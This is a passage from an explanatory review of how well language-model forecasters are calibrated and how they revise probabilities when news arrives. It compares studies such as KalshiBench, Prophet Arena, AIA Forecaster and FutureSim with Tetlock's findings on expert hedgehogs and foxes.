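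Asking for a number without reasons is simpler than changing one of the reasons, but the result is harder to interpret. A different number shows that writing out reasons matters, but if the number stays the same, the reasons may have no effect on it or the model may have done the same work internally. Changing a reason avoids that ambiguity, because a model that relies on its stated reasons should make a predictable error when one of them is wrong.

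## Calibration and overconfidence in models' probabilities

Researchers can eventually check a model's probabilities for overconfidence against outcomes, whether or not its written reasons produced those probabilities. Overconfidence is one of the five hedgehog habits, and studies of it in language models seem to conflict. Some found severe overconfidence, and others found good calibration. AIA Forecaster was so cautious that its developers added a formula to make its forecasts bolder.

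### Measuring overconfidence

Researchers draw a calibration curve to see whether a forecaster is overconfident. They sort the forecasts into groups, such as those above 80%, and plot the share of events that happened in each group against the group's average forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's curve is flatter, because events forecast at 90% happen less than 90% of the time and events forecast at 10% happen more than 10% of the time.

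Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes/no questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. All the questions closed after 1 October 2025, when the models' training data had already ended. Nel gave the models each question and its rules, but no news or market prices, and prompted them to be calibrated. The table sorts the forecasts of Claude Opus 4.5 into five groups.

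| Forecasts | Number of questions | Average forecast | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 68 | 10% | 19% |
| 20–40% | 73 | 30% | 34% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50% | 34% |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69% | 64% |
| 80–100% | 36 | 91% | 69% |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces such a table to one number. If a group contains *n* of the *N* forecasts, has an average forecast of *p*, and a fraction *f* of its events happened, then:

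ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) |*f* − *p*|

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, and the calibration term of the Brier score averages the squares of those gaps. A hedgehog whose forecasts are all 90% and come true 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30.

The ECE depends on how the researcher groups the forecasts. Nel used ten groups and got 0.120 for Claude. The five groups in the table give 0.103, and two groups split at 50% give 0.078, because opposite errors cancel inside a wide group. Narrow groups inflate the ECE because they contain few forecasts, so chance alone produces a gap between *p* and *f*. With ten groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same 300 probabilities as Claude would still have an ECE of about 0.06 on average.

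ECE also ignores direction. A forecaster who says 90% when 60% is right gets the same score as one who says 60% when 90% is right. The slope of a fitted recalibration distinguishes them. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Platt scaling, the usual method of recalibration, replaces each forecast *p* with *p′*, where:

logit(*p′*) = *a* + *b* logit(*p*)

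Logistic regression finds the *a* and *b* that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The constant *a* moves every forecast toward "yes" or "no". A slope *b* below 1 pulls the forecasts toward 50%, which means the forecaster was overconfident, while a slope above 1 pushes them toward 0% or 100%, which means the forecaster was underconfident. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the forecasts need no correction.

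Since logit(0.9) is 2.20 and logit(0.6) is 0.41, the slope *b* that turns the hedgehog's 90% into the warranted 60% is 0.41/2.20, or about 0.18, when *a* is set to 0. The same slope would turn 10% into 40%. A slope of 2 would instead move forecasts away from 50%, turning 70% into 84%. Many pairs of *a* and *b* turn 90% into 60%, so fitting both would require a hedgehog who sometimes gave other probabilities.

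Claude's forecasts varied enough to fit both a slope and a constant. Nel's ten published groups give a slope of about 0.48 (standard error about 0.09) and a constant of −0.28. This correction would turn Claude's 90% into 68% and its 10% into 21%. Claude was clearly overconfident on these questions, though far less so than the hedgehog in the example.

### KalshiBench's other four models

Nel reports much worse calibration for the other models, with ECEs from 0.284 to 0.395. GPT-5.2 at its longest reasoning setting was the worst calibrated. It assigned probabilities above 90% on 104 questions, but only 34% of those events happened, which, taken literally, is a worse record than the hedgehog's.

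The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for a number from 0 to 100 expressing confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions but gave a number below 50 on only one of them, so it was apparently reporting confidence in its own answer. A 95 beside a "no" would then mean a 5% chance of the event. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 show the same mismatch less strongly, and GPT-4.1 probably made the same mistake in Karkar and Chopra's experiment with news. Only Claude's numbers mostly agree with its answers.

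Nel also published each model's average confidence in the answer it favored. That average is nearly the same however the model interpreted the prompt, so comparing it with the share of correct answers is fairer.

| Model | Average confidence in its answer | Correct answers | Gap (points) | Wrong when more than 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
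| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

All five models were still overconfident, and those that claimed more than 90% confidence were wrong far more than one time in ten. But the correction weakens two of Nel's conclusions. Nel found that only Claude, with a Brier score of 0.227, beat always forecasting the 40% base rate, which scores 0.240. GPT-5.2's published score was 0.433, but if its numbers were its confidence in its answers, the published averages imply a score of about 0.25, slightly worse than the base rate's.

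Nel also concludes that long reasoning harms calibration, and suggests that a model may use the extra reasoning to argue for its first guess, as a hedgehog would. The evidence is weak, however, because Nel compares different companies' models, which differ in many other ways. Running GPT-5.2 on the same questions with less reasoning would have been a better test.

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that models were overconfident even when given news. Lu gave 12 older models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to 30 article summaries for each of 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, and averaged five forecasts per question. The models were fairly well calibrated on events they gave less than a 10% chance, but overconfident about events they considered likely. GPT-4.1's probabilities were close to the observed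 frequencies up to about 70%, but above that, events happened much less often than it predicted. Events that Qwen3-32B considered nearly certain happened half the time.

A single slope describes such a lopsided curve badly because it implies the same kind of error at both ends. The direction of the error also depended on the prompt. When Lu had the models write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome, the two Claude models assigned probabilities of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

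### Prophet Arena's small errors

Yang and colleagues also took their questions from Kalshi, but found ECEs of only 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.042 for GPT-5 and 0.043 for Grok 4. Weaker models among the 23 they tested had ECEs between 0.06 and 0.2. The models saw the market's prices, which had an ECE of 0.069, so the best models were better calibrated than they would have been by copying those prices. The researchers excluded forecasts from the last three hours before an outcome, when access to breaking news matters more than judgment.

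Most of the difference from KalshiBench may come from the kind of question. Prophet Arena's 1,367 events contain 72,136 separate yes/no markets, or about 53 per event. An event such as "Who will win the NBA championship?" has one market for each team, and nearly all of the teams will lose. Suppose favorites win 30% of the time, but a forecaster gives the favorite among 30 teams a 60% chance and divides the other 40% equally among the rest. The forecast for the favorite is 30 points too high. Each of the other 29 teams gets 1.4% when it should get 2.4%, an error of one point. The ECE over all 30 markets is 0.02, which is lower than that of any model in the study, even though the forecaster badly overrates every favorite.

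This doesn't show that the models overrate favorites. Unlike a hedgehog, Yang and colleagues' best-calibrated model, o3, was almost always right when it gave an extreme probability. But those extreme forecasts must include many easy ones about long shots. The researchers' results held after they rebalanced the questions, 76% of which were about sports, across subjects. But that doesn't remove the long shots within each event, so a separate calibration curve for the favorites would be more informative.

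### Forecasts that are too cautious

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) say they think language models have the opposite fault and hedge toward 50%. For example, they write, a model may give 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. They suspect that training on human ratings causes the hedging, and found that changing the prompt did little to reduce it. In their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, ten agents search for news independently, and another agent investigates their disagreements and can revise the average. Platt scaling then adjusts the final number to correct for the hedging.

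The developers set *a* to 0 and *b* to √3, or about 1.73, a value that other researchers had proposed for combining forecasts. This correction changes 60% to 67% and 90% to 98%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, it improved the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Most of the gain came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. A slope of 2.27 fit these questions best, but the developers kept √3 to avoid tailoring the system to the benchmark. When they instead fitted the correction to a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, a smaller improvement.

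Even a slope of 2.27 would turn 60% into only about 71%, so the illustration of 85% exaggerates the problem. The two examples of hedging in the paper's appendix are also weak. In one, OpenAI's o3 estimated the probability that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. It found that the index had risen in about 61% of past months, considered several risks, and answered 60%. The index rose, but one outcome doesn't show that 60% was too low, and the Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers to stay near the base rate.

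In the other example, o3 estimated the probability that the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, from which o3 calculated a 0.13% chance of his losing it in any week. That implies about a 99.4% chance of his keeping it for the month. The model answered 97%, partly to cover "low-but-non-zero unknowns". But the month included the Paris Olympics, where swimmers are likelier than usual to break records, so it was reasonable to go somewhat below 99.4%. The fitted slope is much better evidence of caution than either example.

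Metaculus also applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. This improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and neither gain was likely due to chance. However, Platt scaling can improve scores by correcting either overconfidence or underconfidence, so these gains don't show which problem the bots had.

Tests of newer models suggest that they need less correction. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a system that searches for evidence, combines several runs and sees the crowd's forecast on market questions. On 400 ForecastBench questions from late 2025, recalibration brought no statistically clear gain when the system used Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, recalibration raised the score on ForecastBench's 100-point index by 0.72 points when the model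 saw the crowd's forecast and by 1.48 points when it did not. For a system scoring 70, the larger gain lowers the Brier score by about 0.009.

In Metaculus' contests before 2026, the bot team's head-to-head scores were skewed toward large losses, as would happen if the bots sometimes made very confident mistakes. Metaculus found only a slight skew in Spring 2026.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the five studies' conditions.

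| Study | What the models received | Forecasts combined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nel | The question and its rules | None | Overconfident |
| Lu | News summaries | Average of five | Overconfident about likely events |
| Yang and colleagues | News summaries and market prices | None | Small calibration errors |
| Alur and colleagues | Their own searches, and prices for market questions | Ten, plus a supervising agent | Underconfident |
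| Murphy | Their own searches, and prices for market questions | Five | No clear gain from recalibration with the strongest model |

Models seem better calibrated when they have more information. Murphy's tests of Kimi K2.5 changed only whether the model saw the crowd's forecast, and recalibration helped about twice as much without it. Lu's models had news and were still overconfident, so a market price or a better search may improve calibration more than news summaries do. Missing news does not make overconfidence inevitable, however. A forecaster who knew nothing about Nel's questions could have been perfectly calibrated by answering 40% each time, but the models kept giving extreme probabilities about events on which they had no recent evidence.

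Averaging probably explains much of the caution in AIA Forecaster, since the average of several forecasts is less extreme than the forecasts themselves. On the same questions, the best slope for the median forecast of about eight superforecasters per question was 1.72, and training on ratings of chatbot answers can't explain their caution. The similar corrections for the humans and the AI system suggest that combining forecasts is a large part of the cause for both. AIA Forecaster's best slope was higher, at 2.27, so some of its caution may come from the model itself, but measuring that would require fitting a slope to each run separately.

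Alur and colleagues' comparison with the superforecasters holds despite this objection. Their own system scored better even when they gave the superforecasters the slope that worked best for them and kept the borrowed slope for the system.

Model generation also matters, although no study isolates it. Lu notes that GPT-3-generation models tended to give very high or very low probabilities, which made their forecasts worse than always answering 50%. Models from 2025 are clearly better than that. But Nel's models were newer than Lu's and still overconfident, so progress between generations does not eliminate the effect of having no news.

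Overconfidence in models therefore depends heavily on how people use them. A model that answers once from memory is overconfident, though less so than a hedgehog. The systems that lead the forecasting contests search for news and combine several runs, and the evidence suggests their probabilities are about right or too cautious. Hedgehogs became more overconfident with expertise, whereas models seem to become less overconfident as they get more information.

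### Confidence in factual answers

Many more studies have tested models' confidence on factual and reasoning questions, where researchers already know the answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident in their favored answers, and 79% of those answers were right. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they answered 59% correctly, and underconfident on easy science questions.

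Psychologists call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect, and have found it in people since the 1970s. Part of it needs no psychological explanation. If confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does from one test to another. A model might be right on 50% of hard questions and 95% of easy ones while its confidence moves only from 70% to 88%. It would then be overconfident on the hard test and underconfident on the easy one. The same effect could produce part of the disagreement among the forecasting studies, since Nel's questions were hard for models without news, and forecasting becomes easier with news and a market price.

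One of Michael and colleagues' tests resembles forecasting. Given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, a model predicts the age at death and states the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the correct probability. For the one-year range, the models' stated probability averaged 34%, while the correct figure was 10%. But over the whole test, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than the six chat models. The reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5% when the correct figure was 54.2%, while the chat models' was 66.5% when the correct figure was 52.8%. This contradicts Nel's suggestion that longer reasoning harms calibration, although the test compared different models, not one model at two settings.

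Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, looked for the source of models' overconfidence. They tested six openly available models on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, before and after the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised ECE by 0.13. The researchers then showed the chatbots a question and an answer, and asked for their percentage confidence that the answer was right. Their confidence averaged 18 points higher when the conversation presented the answer as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's.

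Alur and colleagues blame chatbot training for making models too cautious, while Nel blames it for making them overconfident. Both may be right about different tasks, since a chatbot may learn both to defend an answer it has given and to avoid committing itself on an open question. KalshiBench asked for a "yes" or "no" before the probability, which may have raised models' confidence by giving them an answer to defend. AIA Forecaster's agents estimate the chance of an event without first choosing a side. Asking the same model the same questions in both formats would test this explanation.

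Overconfidence about facts is only indirect evidence about overconfidence in forecasts. Factual questions already have answers, so an ideal model would answer them all correctly with 100% confidence, but even an ideal forecaster would have to give some events a 60% chance. The factual tests also measure a model's confidence in the option it picked, while a forecaster has to judge an event that somebody else described, usually with a base rate and often with news and a market price. The life-expectancy test is closer to forecasting than the trivia tests are because the best answer is a probability from a comparison class, and the reasoning models did well on it.

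### Capping extreme probabilities

Some bot makers cap their forecasts, for example so that the bot never goes above 98% or below 2%. They do this because Metaculus' scoring depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Suppose the cap lowers a forecast from 99.9% to 98%. If the event happens, the cap lowers the bot's score by 100 × ln(0.999/0.98), or 1.9 points. If the event does not happen, the bot has given the actual outcome 2% instead of 0.1%, and the cap raises its score by 100 × ln(0.02/0.001), or 300 points. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about one in 160 of these forecasts is wrong, whereas a well-calibrated 99.9% forecast would be wrong only once in a thousand times.

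The Brier score gives less reason to cap forecasts. The same cap lowers the score by at most 0.038 when a forecast is wrong and raises it by 0.0004 when the forecast is right, so it helps only if more than about one in 95 capped forecasts is wrong. A single forecast can score no worse than 1, so one bad miss among hundreds of questions barely changes the average, whereas on Metaculus it can wipe out the gains from dozens of good forecasts.

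Forecasting bots can be wrong at 99.9% for reasons that have little to do with the event, such as misreading the resolution criteria, relying on old news or inventing a fact. Developers in Metaculus' contests have reported bots that mistook an open question for a settled one and submitted a near-certain forecast. The model's probability may be sensible given its premises, but it doesn't account for the chance that those premises are wrong. If such errors occur on 1% of questions, no forecast above 99% can be justified, however strong the evidence looks.

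In its survey of the Fall 2025 contest, Metaculus found that capping correlated more strongly with score among prize winners than any other practice did (correlation 0.48, *p* = 0.005). Seven of the top 15 winners capped their forecasts, compared with four of the other 14. The difference in numbers is small, and careful developers may be more likely to use a cap, but the way the score is calculated gives a reason to expect capping to help.

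Capping and recalibration can work in opposite directions. AIA Forecaster's slope of 1.73 turns 98% into 99.9%, the kind of extreme forecast a cap is meant to prevent. A bot could still sensibly use both, because its mid-range forecasts may be too close to 50% while its most extreme ones include a few large errors, and no single slope can correct both faults. Murphy limits each run's forecast to between 2% and 98%, and to between 5% and 95% if the run ends before the model submits an answer.

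A cap also rules out some correct forecasts. In a 30-team championship, a 2% minimum for each of the 29 weaker teams would leave at most 42% for the favorite, however dominant it was. The cap doesn't change the reasoning behind the forecast either. A bot that has settled on one explanation and ignored the rest will submit 98% instead of 99.9%, and lose less when it is wrong.

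## How models revise forecasts when news arrives

A sound forecast can become badly wrong within months if the forecaster ignores the news. Tetlock found that hedgehogs were slow to revise their forecasts, and he measured this by comparing their revisions with those required by probability theory.

### How far news should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the warranted revision. The forecaster turns the probability into odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the news would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not:

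New odds = old odds × P(news if event) / P(news if no event)

The cautious rationale for the OpenAI question ended at 4%, and its writer would have gone higher on news that the company had chosen banks. Suppose the chance of such a report within the next month is 60% if OpenAI goes on to file in time and 10% if it doesn't. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the odds from 1:24 to 6:24 and the forecast from 4% to 20%. If the month passes without a report, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.9 and the forecast falls to 1.8%.

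The forecaster can calculate both revisions before any news arrives. The chance of a report is 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1, or 12%. So the forecast has a 12% chance of rising to 20% and an 88% chance of falling to 1.8%, and the weighted average of the two is 4%, the same as today's forecast. This holds for any evidence, so someone who expects their forecast to be higher next month, on average, should raise it now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

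The property lets researchers test forecasters without waiting for outcomes. If a forecaster moved only from 4% to 7% on the report about the banks, later news would push the forecast up by another 13 points on average, so early rises would predict later ones. If the forecaster overreacted, later news would tend to reverse the first move. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) derives a formal test that uses only the revisions. Such tests need many forecasts, since even a sound forecaster will sometimes revise upward five times in a row.

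### How Tetlock's experts revised

Before an event, Tetlock asked experts how confident they were in their own understanding of the situation, how likely the event was if they were right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Once the outcome was known, he asked again how confident they were in their own view. He could then compare each expert's new confidence with what Bayes' rule implied from their earlier answers, so the comparison didn't depend on his own judgment of the evidence.

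Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a view that gives an event an 80% chance, while the rival view gives it 20%. The event does not happen. That outcome was four times as likely under the rival view, so the odds in favor of the expert's view should fall from 4 to 1 to even, and the expert's confidence from 80% to 50%. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when a result surprised them, foxes revised their confidence by about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by 19%. In this example, the fox would end at 62% and the hedgehog at 74%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after a failure.

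The same exercise exposed an error in the original forecasts. The expert in the example should give the event a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, because the expert's own view may be wrong. Collins writes that experts almost always calculated the odds as if their interpretation were correct, which would give 80% in this example. Neglecting the rival view therefore makes experts overconfident before the event as well as slow to revise their forecasts after it.

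Many experts whose forecasts failed said the event had nearly happened. Others said theirs was the right mistake to make because it erred on the side of safety, and some hedgehogs said the questions covered too short a period for long-term trends to show. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, also lists bad luck and bad timing as defences. Any of these may be true in a particular case, but the gap between hedgehogs and foxes remained after Tetlock adjusted his scoring to allow for near misses and right mistakes. Long-term trends can't excuse hedgehogs as a group either, since they held opposing ideologies and only a few could be right about where the world was heading.

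Experts also applied the near-miss defence selectively. Tetlock (1998) found that experts with a high need for closure and simplicity, a trait close to the hedgehog end of his later scale, were especially likely to accept that history had almost gone another way when this protected their failed forecasts. They were also especially likely to reject the idea when it threatened their preferred account of the past. In a public talk, Tetlock (2007) described how advisers on the left and the right had explained away their mistakes about Gorbachev and the Soviet collapse. These advisers had an explanation ready for every outcome, so events could not change their minds.

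### Small steps, taken often

How quickly a forecaster revises depends on how often they revise as well as on the size of each revision. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 Good Judgment Project volunteers who forecast 481 questions over four years. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at each revision, while superforecasters made about five and moved by 11 points. Volunteers who made small, frequent revisions were about half a standard deviation more accurate than average, and those who made large, infrequent revisions were about half a standard deviation less accurate.

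Volunteers who made small revisions tended to have accurate first forecasts, which needed little correction. Frequent revision was not associated with better first forecasts, but it was the best predictor of accurate final ones. Volunteers who often re-entered the same number to confirm their earlier judgment tended to do worse.

To check whether volunteers revised their forecasts too little, the researchers recalculated every forecast as if each revision had been larger or smaller. Making revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the average Brier score by only 0.3%, which suggests that the volunteers as a group revised by roughly the right amount when they revised at all. A forecaster can respond fully to the news through many two-point changes, so a test for hedgehog-like revision has to compare the total change with the evidence.

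### FutureSim

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents revise forecasts by replaying about three months of news to them, from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026. Its 330 questions were based on Al Jazeera articles. On each simulated day, an agent could search millions of news articles published up to that date, submit or change forecasts on any open question, and then move on to the next day. The agent had to come up with possible answers itself and could assign probabilities to up to five. When a question was settled, the answer appeared in the agent's files so it could learn from its mistakes.

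The score for each question is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors over all the answers. It runs from 1 for complete confidence in the right answer to −1 for complete confidence in a wrong one, and a model that makes no forecast scores 0. GPT-5.5 did best by a wide margin, and its favored answer was right on 25% of the questions. It was also the only model whose first-day forecasts scored above zero.

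The researchers also tested how well GPT-5.5 used the news. Its accuracy was 17.9% with no new articles after the first day and 24.8% with daily news. It reached 31.2% when it was first asked each question one day before the answer was due. Revising day by day therefore captured only about half of the improvement possible from the news.

One would expect this pattern from a hedgehog that clings to its first forecast, but the agents being compared also differed in workload. The agent asked for the first time had no earlier forecast to cling to and dealt with one question at a time. The agent in the simulation had to manage hundreds of open questions over some 3,700 steps and may not have returned to some of them. A cleaner experiment would give each agent one question at a time and show the old forecast to half of the agents.

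Another test points more directly to anchoring. All five models started from the same poor forecasts, made by the weakest model, Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved on them by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 by less, and Qwen hardly at all. After three months none had reached zero, the score for making no forecasts, even though they could see that their settled forecasts were scoring badly. The stronger models had scored better when they started from their own forecasts, so they were able to replace the bad ones but did not do so enough.

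Some of this failure to revise came from not revisiting forecasts. In early runs of FutureSim, DeepSeek and Qwen submitted forecasts on the first day and then kept skipping to the next day until the researchers added instructions that encouraged revision. DeepSeek then revised its forecast on almost every question and improved substantially, which suggests that it had lacked a habit of checking more than it had resisted evidence. Tetlock's hedgehogs, by contrast, barely changed their views even when he showed them their failed forecasts and asked them to reconsider.

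Hedgehog traits do not always occur together. GLM 5.1 made the fewest revisions of the five models but was the least overconfident when wrong. Only 3.7% of its wrong answers had a probability of at least one half, compared with 27.4% for GPT-5.5, the most accurate model.

Goel and colleagues also saw models treat explanations and lessons in their own notes as established facts, which led to confident mistakes. That resembles a hedgehog building on a favorite theory. But the three models that the researchers ran without such notes did worse. The notes sometimes stopped an agent from abandoning a reasonable forecast when a search returned weak or outdated articles.

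On questions that also had a Polymarket price, GPT-5.5's revisions generally moved with the market. They were ahead of it on the Super Bowl and the Portuguese presidential runoff, and slightly behind it on the choice of Nepal's prime minister, partly because the agents could not read social media. The model did much worse than the market on the Grammy awards and a British parliamentary by-election.

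### Slow absorption of news

Yang and colleagues made a larger comparison between models and traders using Prophet Arena, the benchmark built on Kalshi markets. They grouped forecasts by how long before the outcome the models made them. Far in advance, several leading models had better Brier scores than the market. Both the models and the market became more accurate as the outcome approached, but the market improved faster and was the most accurate in the final hours.

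Traders can watch a match or a press conference live, but the models in Prophet Arena depend on a summary from a separate search system. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the models are reluctant to revise their forecasts. However, the models also received recent market prices and could have copied them, so the finding does show that they made poor use of one piece of current information.

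Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, measured how models revise individual forecasts. They collected 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a later news item, and asked models for a probability with and without the news. They then compared the difference with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period. The crowd's revision is a better standard here than the final outcome, because evidence for an event should raise its forecast probability even if the event never happens.

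The researchers concluded that models usually move their forecasts in the right direction but much too little. Their figures don't support the claim about direction. The best model agreed with the crowd on "up", "down" or "no change" 35% of the time, about what guessing among three options would achieve. When the researchers asked only which way the news pointed, without asking for probabilities, the best agreement rose to 49%. These models, which are tiny by current standards at 8 billion parameters or fewer, were somewhat better at interpreting news than at expressing it in numbers.

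The design may also have made models look less responsive than they were. They answered on a scale with ten labeled steps, so a rise from 60% to 63% would usually leave their answer unchanged, but the researchers counted any movement by the crowd as a change. The crowd had also read everything published since the question opened, while the model saw one item. Supplying all the earlier items did not help, however, and it lowered agreement with the crowd for the two larger models, which more often reported a change when the crowd had not moved.

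*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests forecasters on events in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, and proposes revealing the game in stages to see how they revise their forecasts. Researchers could run the same game many times from each stage and count how often an event follows. This would closely estimate the right probability before and after each piece of news, giving them a standard for judging revisions that nobody has for real events.

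### Revisions that the first forecast predicts

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes while a model reasons. A separate model, GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and estimated the probability it expressed. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes:

Change in probability = *a* + *M* × earlier probability + error

For a sound forecaster, *M* is 0 because the earlier probability does not predict the direction of the next change. A positive *M* means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three kinds of instructions. On forecasting questions, when the model reasoned alone, *M* was positive in all 18 combinations of model and instructions, and statistically significant in 15.

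The entrenchment score *M* averaged 0.037 per step. At that rate, the gap between an event that starts at 80% and one that starts at 20% would grow by about 2 points in the first step, and from 60 points to about 86 over ten steps. Entrenchment was stronger on contested questions of value, where *M* averaged 0.103. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none was significant, so arguing against an opponent may remove the effect.

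A positive score could also come from the way models write. A rationale often begins with a noncommittal overview and ends with a firm conclusion, so the probability a reader infers from the text would become more extreme even if the model's forecast had been the same from the start. Errors in GPT-4o's readings have the opposite effect, yet the scores were still positive. If GPT-4o happens to read an early step as too high, its next reading will probably be lower, which makes *M* look negative.

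The models with stronger entrenchment had worse Brier scores, and in these tests an entrenchment score of about 0.04 went with forecasts worse than always answering 50%. But the models received no news, so the study shows them becoming entrenched through their own reasoning and doesn't test whether they resist evidence against their opinions. He and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they did not systematically study models trained to reason at length. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same principle to a model that answers one question repeatedly and sees its earlier answers. Its belief should not drift there either, because the only new "evidence" is its own output.

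### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

Most forecasting agents collect search results in one growing transcript and produce a probability at the end. Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, also makes the model keep a short written belief state with a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against the event, and the questions still open. At each of up to ten steps, the model reads this record and the latest search results, rewrites the record, and either searches again or submits its forecast. The process is Bayesian in form, but the model writes each new probability itself, without a formula.

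Murphy ran the system with and without the belief state on about 400 ForecastBench questions. The table gives scores on ForecastBench's 100-point index, where higher is better.

| Model | Score without the belief state | Change with it | Change on market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | +5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The belief state clearly helped the two Gemini models but not GPT-5.4, and Murphy could not establish why. It also cut the typical spread between the Gemini models' repeated runs on the same market question from about 10 points to 3, so it may keep a model from being swayed by whatever its latest search returns. In another test on 100 questions, Murphy deleted the older transcript and left the model with only its latest record and search results. The score rose by 2.4 points. The margin of error includes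 zero, but the record seems to have left out little that mattered.

The revisions can still be uneven. In one run, the question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The model started at 50% and fell to 5% after its first search, on the grounds that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then read about President Trump's executive order and the change on Google Maps, and jumped to 65%. It stayed there for seven more steps, even after it found that the site used fixed map images. It took this into account only when it submitted its forecast, which dropped to 28%. The name did not appear in time, so the last revision made the forecast more accurate. But swings of 60 and 37 points look more like the large, infrequent revisions of weak human forecasters than the small steps of good ones.

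Murphy also tried calculating the probability with Bayes' rule. A model rated each set of search results twice, from 0 to 10, for how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen and how typical they would be if it were not. The likelihood ratio was the first rating divided by the second, with 0.5 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. Because successive articles often repeat one another, Murphy weakened each ratio by raising it to a power below 1. With ratings of 8 and 4 and a power of 0.35, the ratio is (8.5/4.5)^0.35, or 1.25, which raises a forecast of 20% to 24%.

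The best version of this method scored 65.7 on 80 questions, while the model's own revisions scored 70.4 on the same evidence. The formula scored lower even though Murphy had given it an advantage by choosing the power that worked best on those questions. Bayes' rule needs accurate likelihood ratios to give accurate results, and the model estimated the overall probability better than it estimated those ratios.

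### Forecasts that contradict each other

The rule that a forecast must equal the average of its possible revisions also applies to questions asked on the same day. In the OpenAI example, a forecaster who sees a 12% chance that banks are chosen, and gives 20% if they are and 1.8% if they are not, must give 4% overall. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this rule and nine others into tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. The simplest requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Another requires the chance of *P* times the chance of *Q* given *P* to equal the chance of both.

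The researchers measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could be sure of making by betting against the forecasts. For a question and its opposite, the guaranteed profit is:

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

Here *p* is the probability given to the event and *q* the probability given to its opposite. Answers of 50% and 60% yield about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failing, and answers of 50% and 51% yield about 0.0001.

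The researchers put each question separately to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores, with a correlation above 0.9 for the test of conditional probabilities. That test is harder to pass without skill. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything is consistent about an event and its opposite, but fails the conditional test because it gives 50% for two events both happening when its other answers imply 25%. The researchers then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the tests it was adjusted for but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Consistency therefore seems to be more a sign of forecasting skill than a cause of it.

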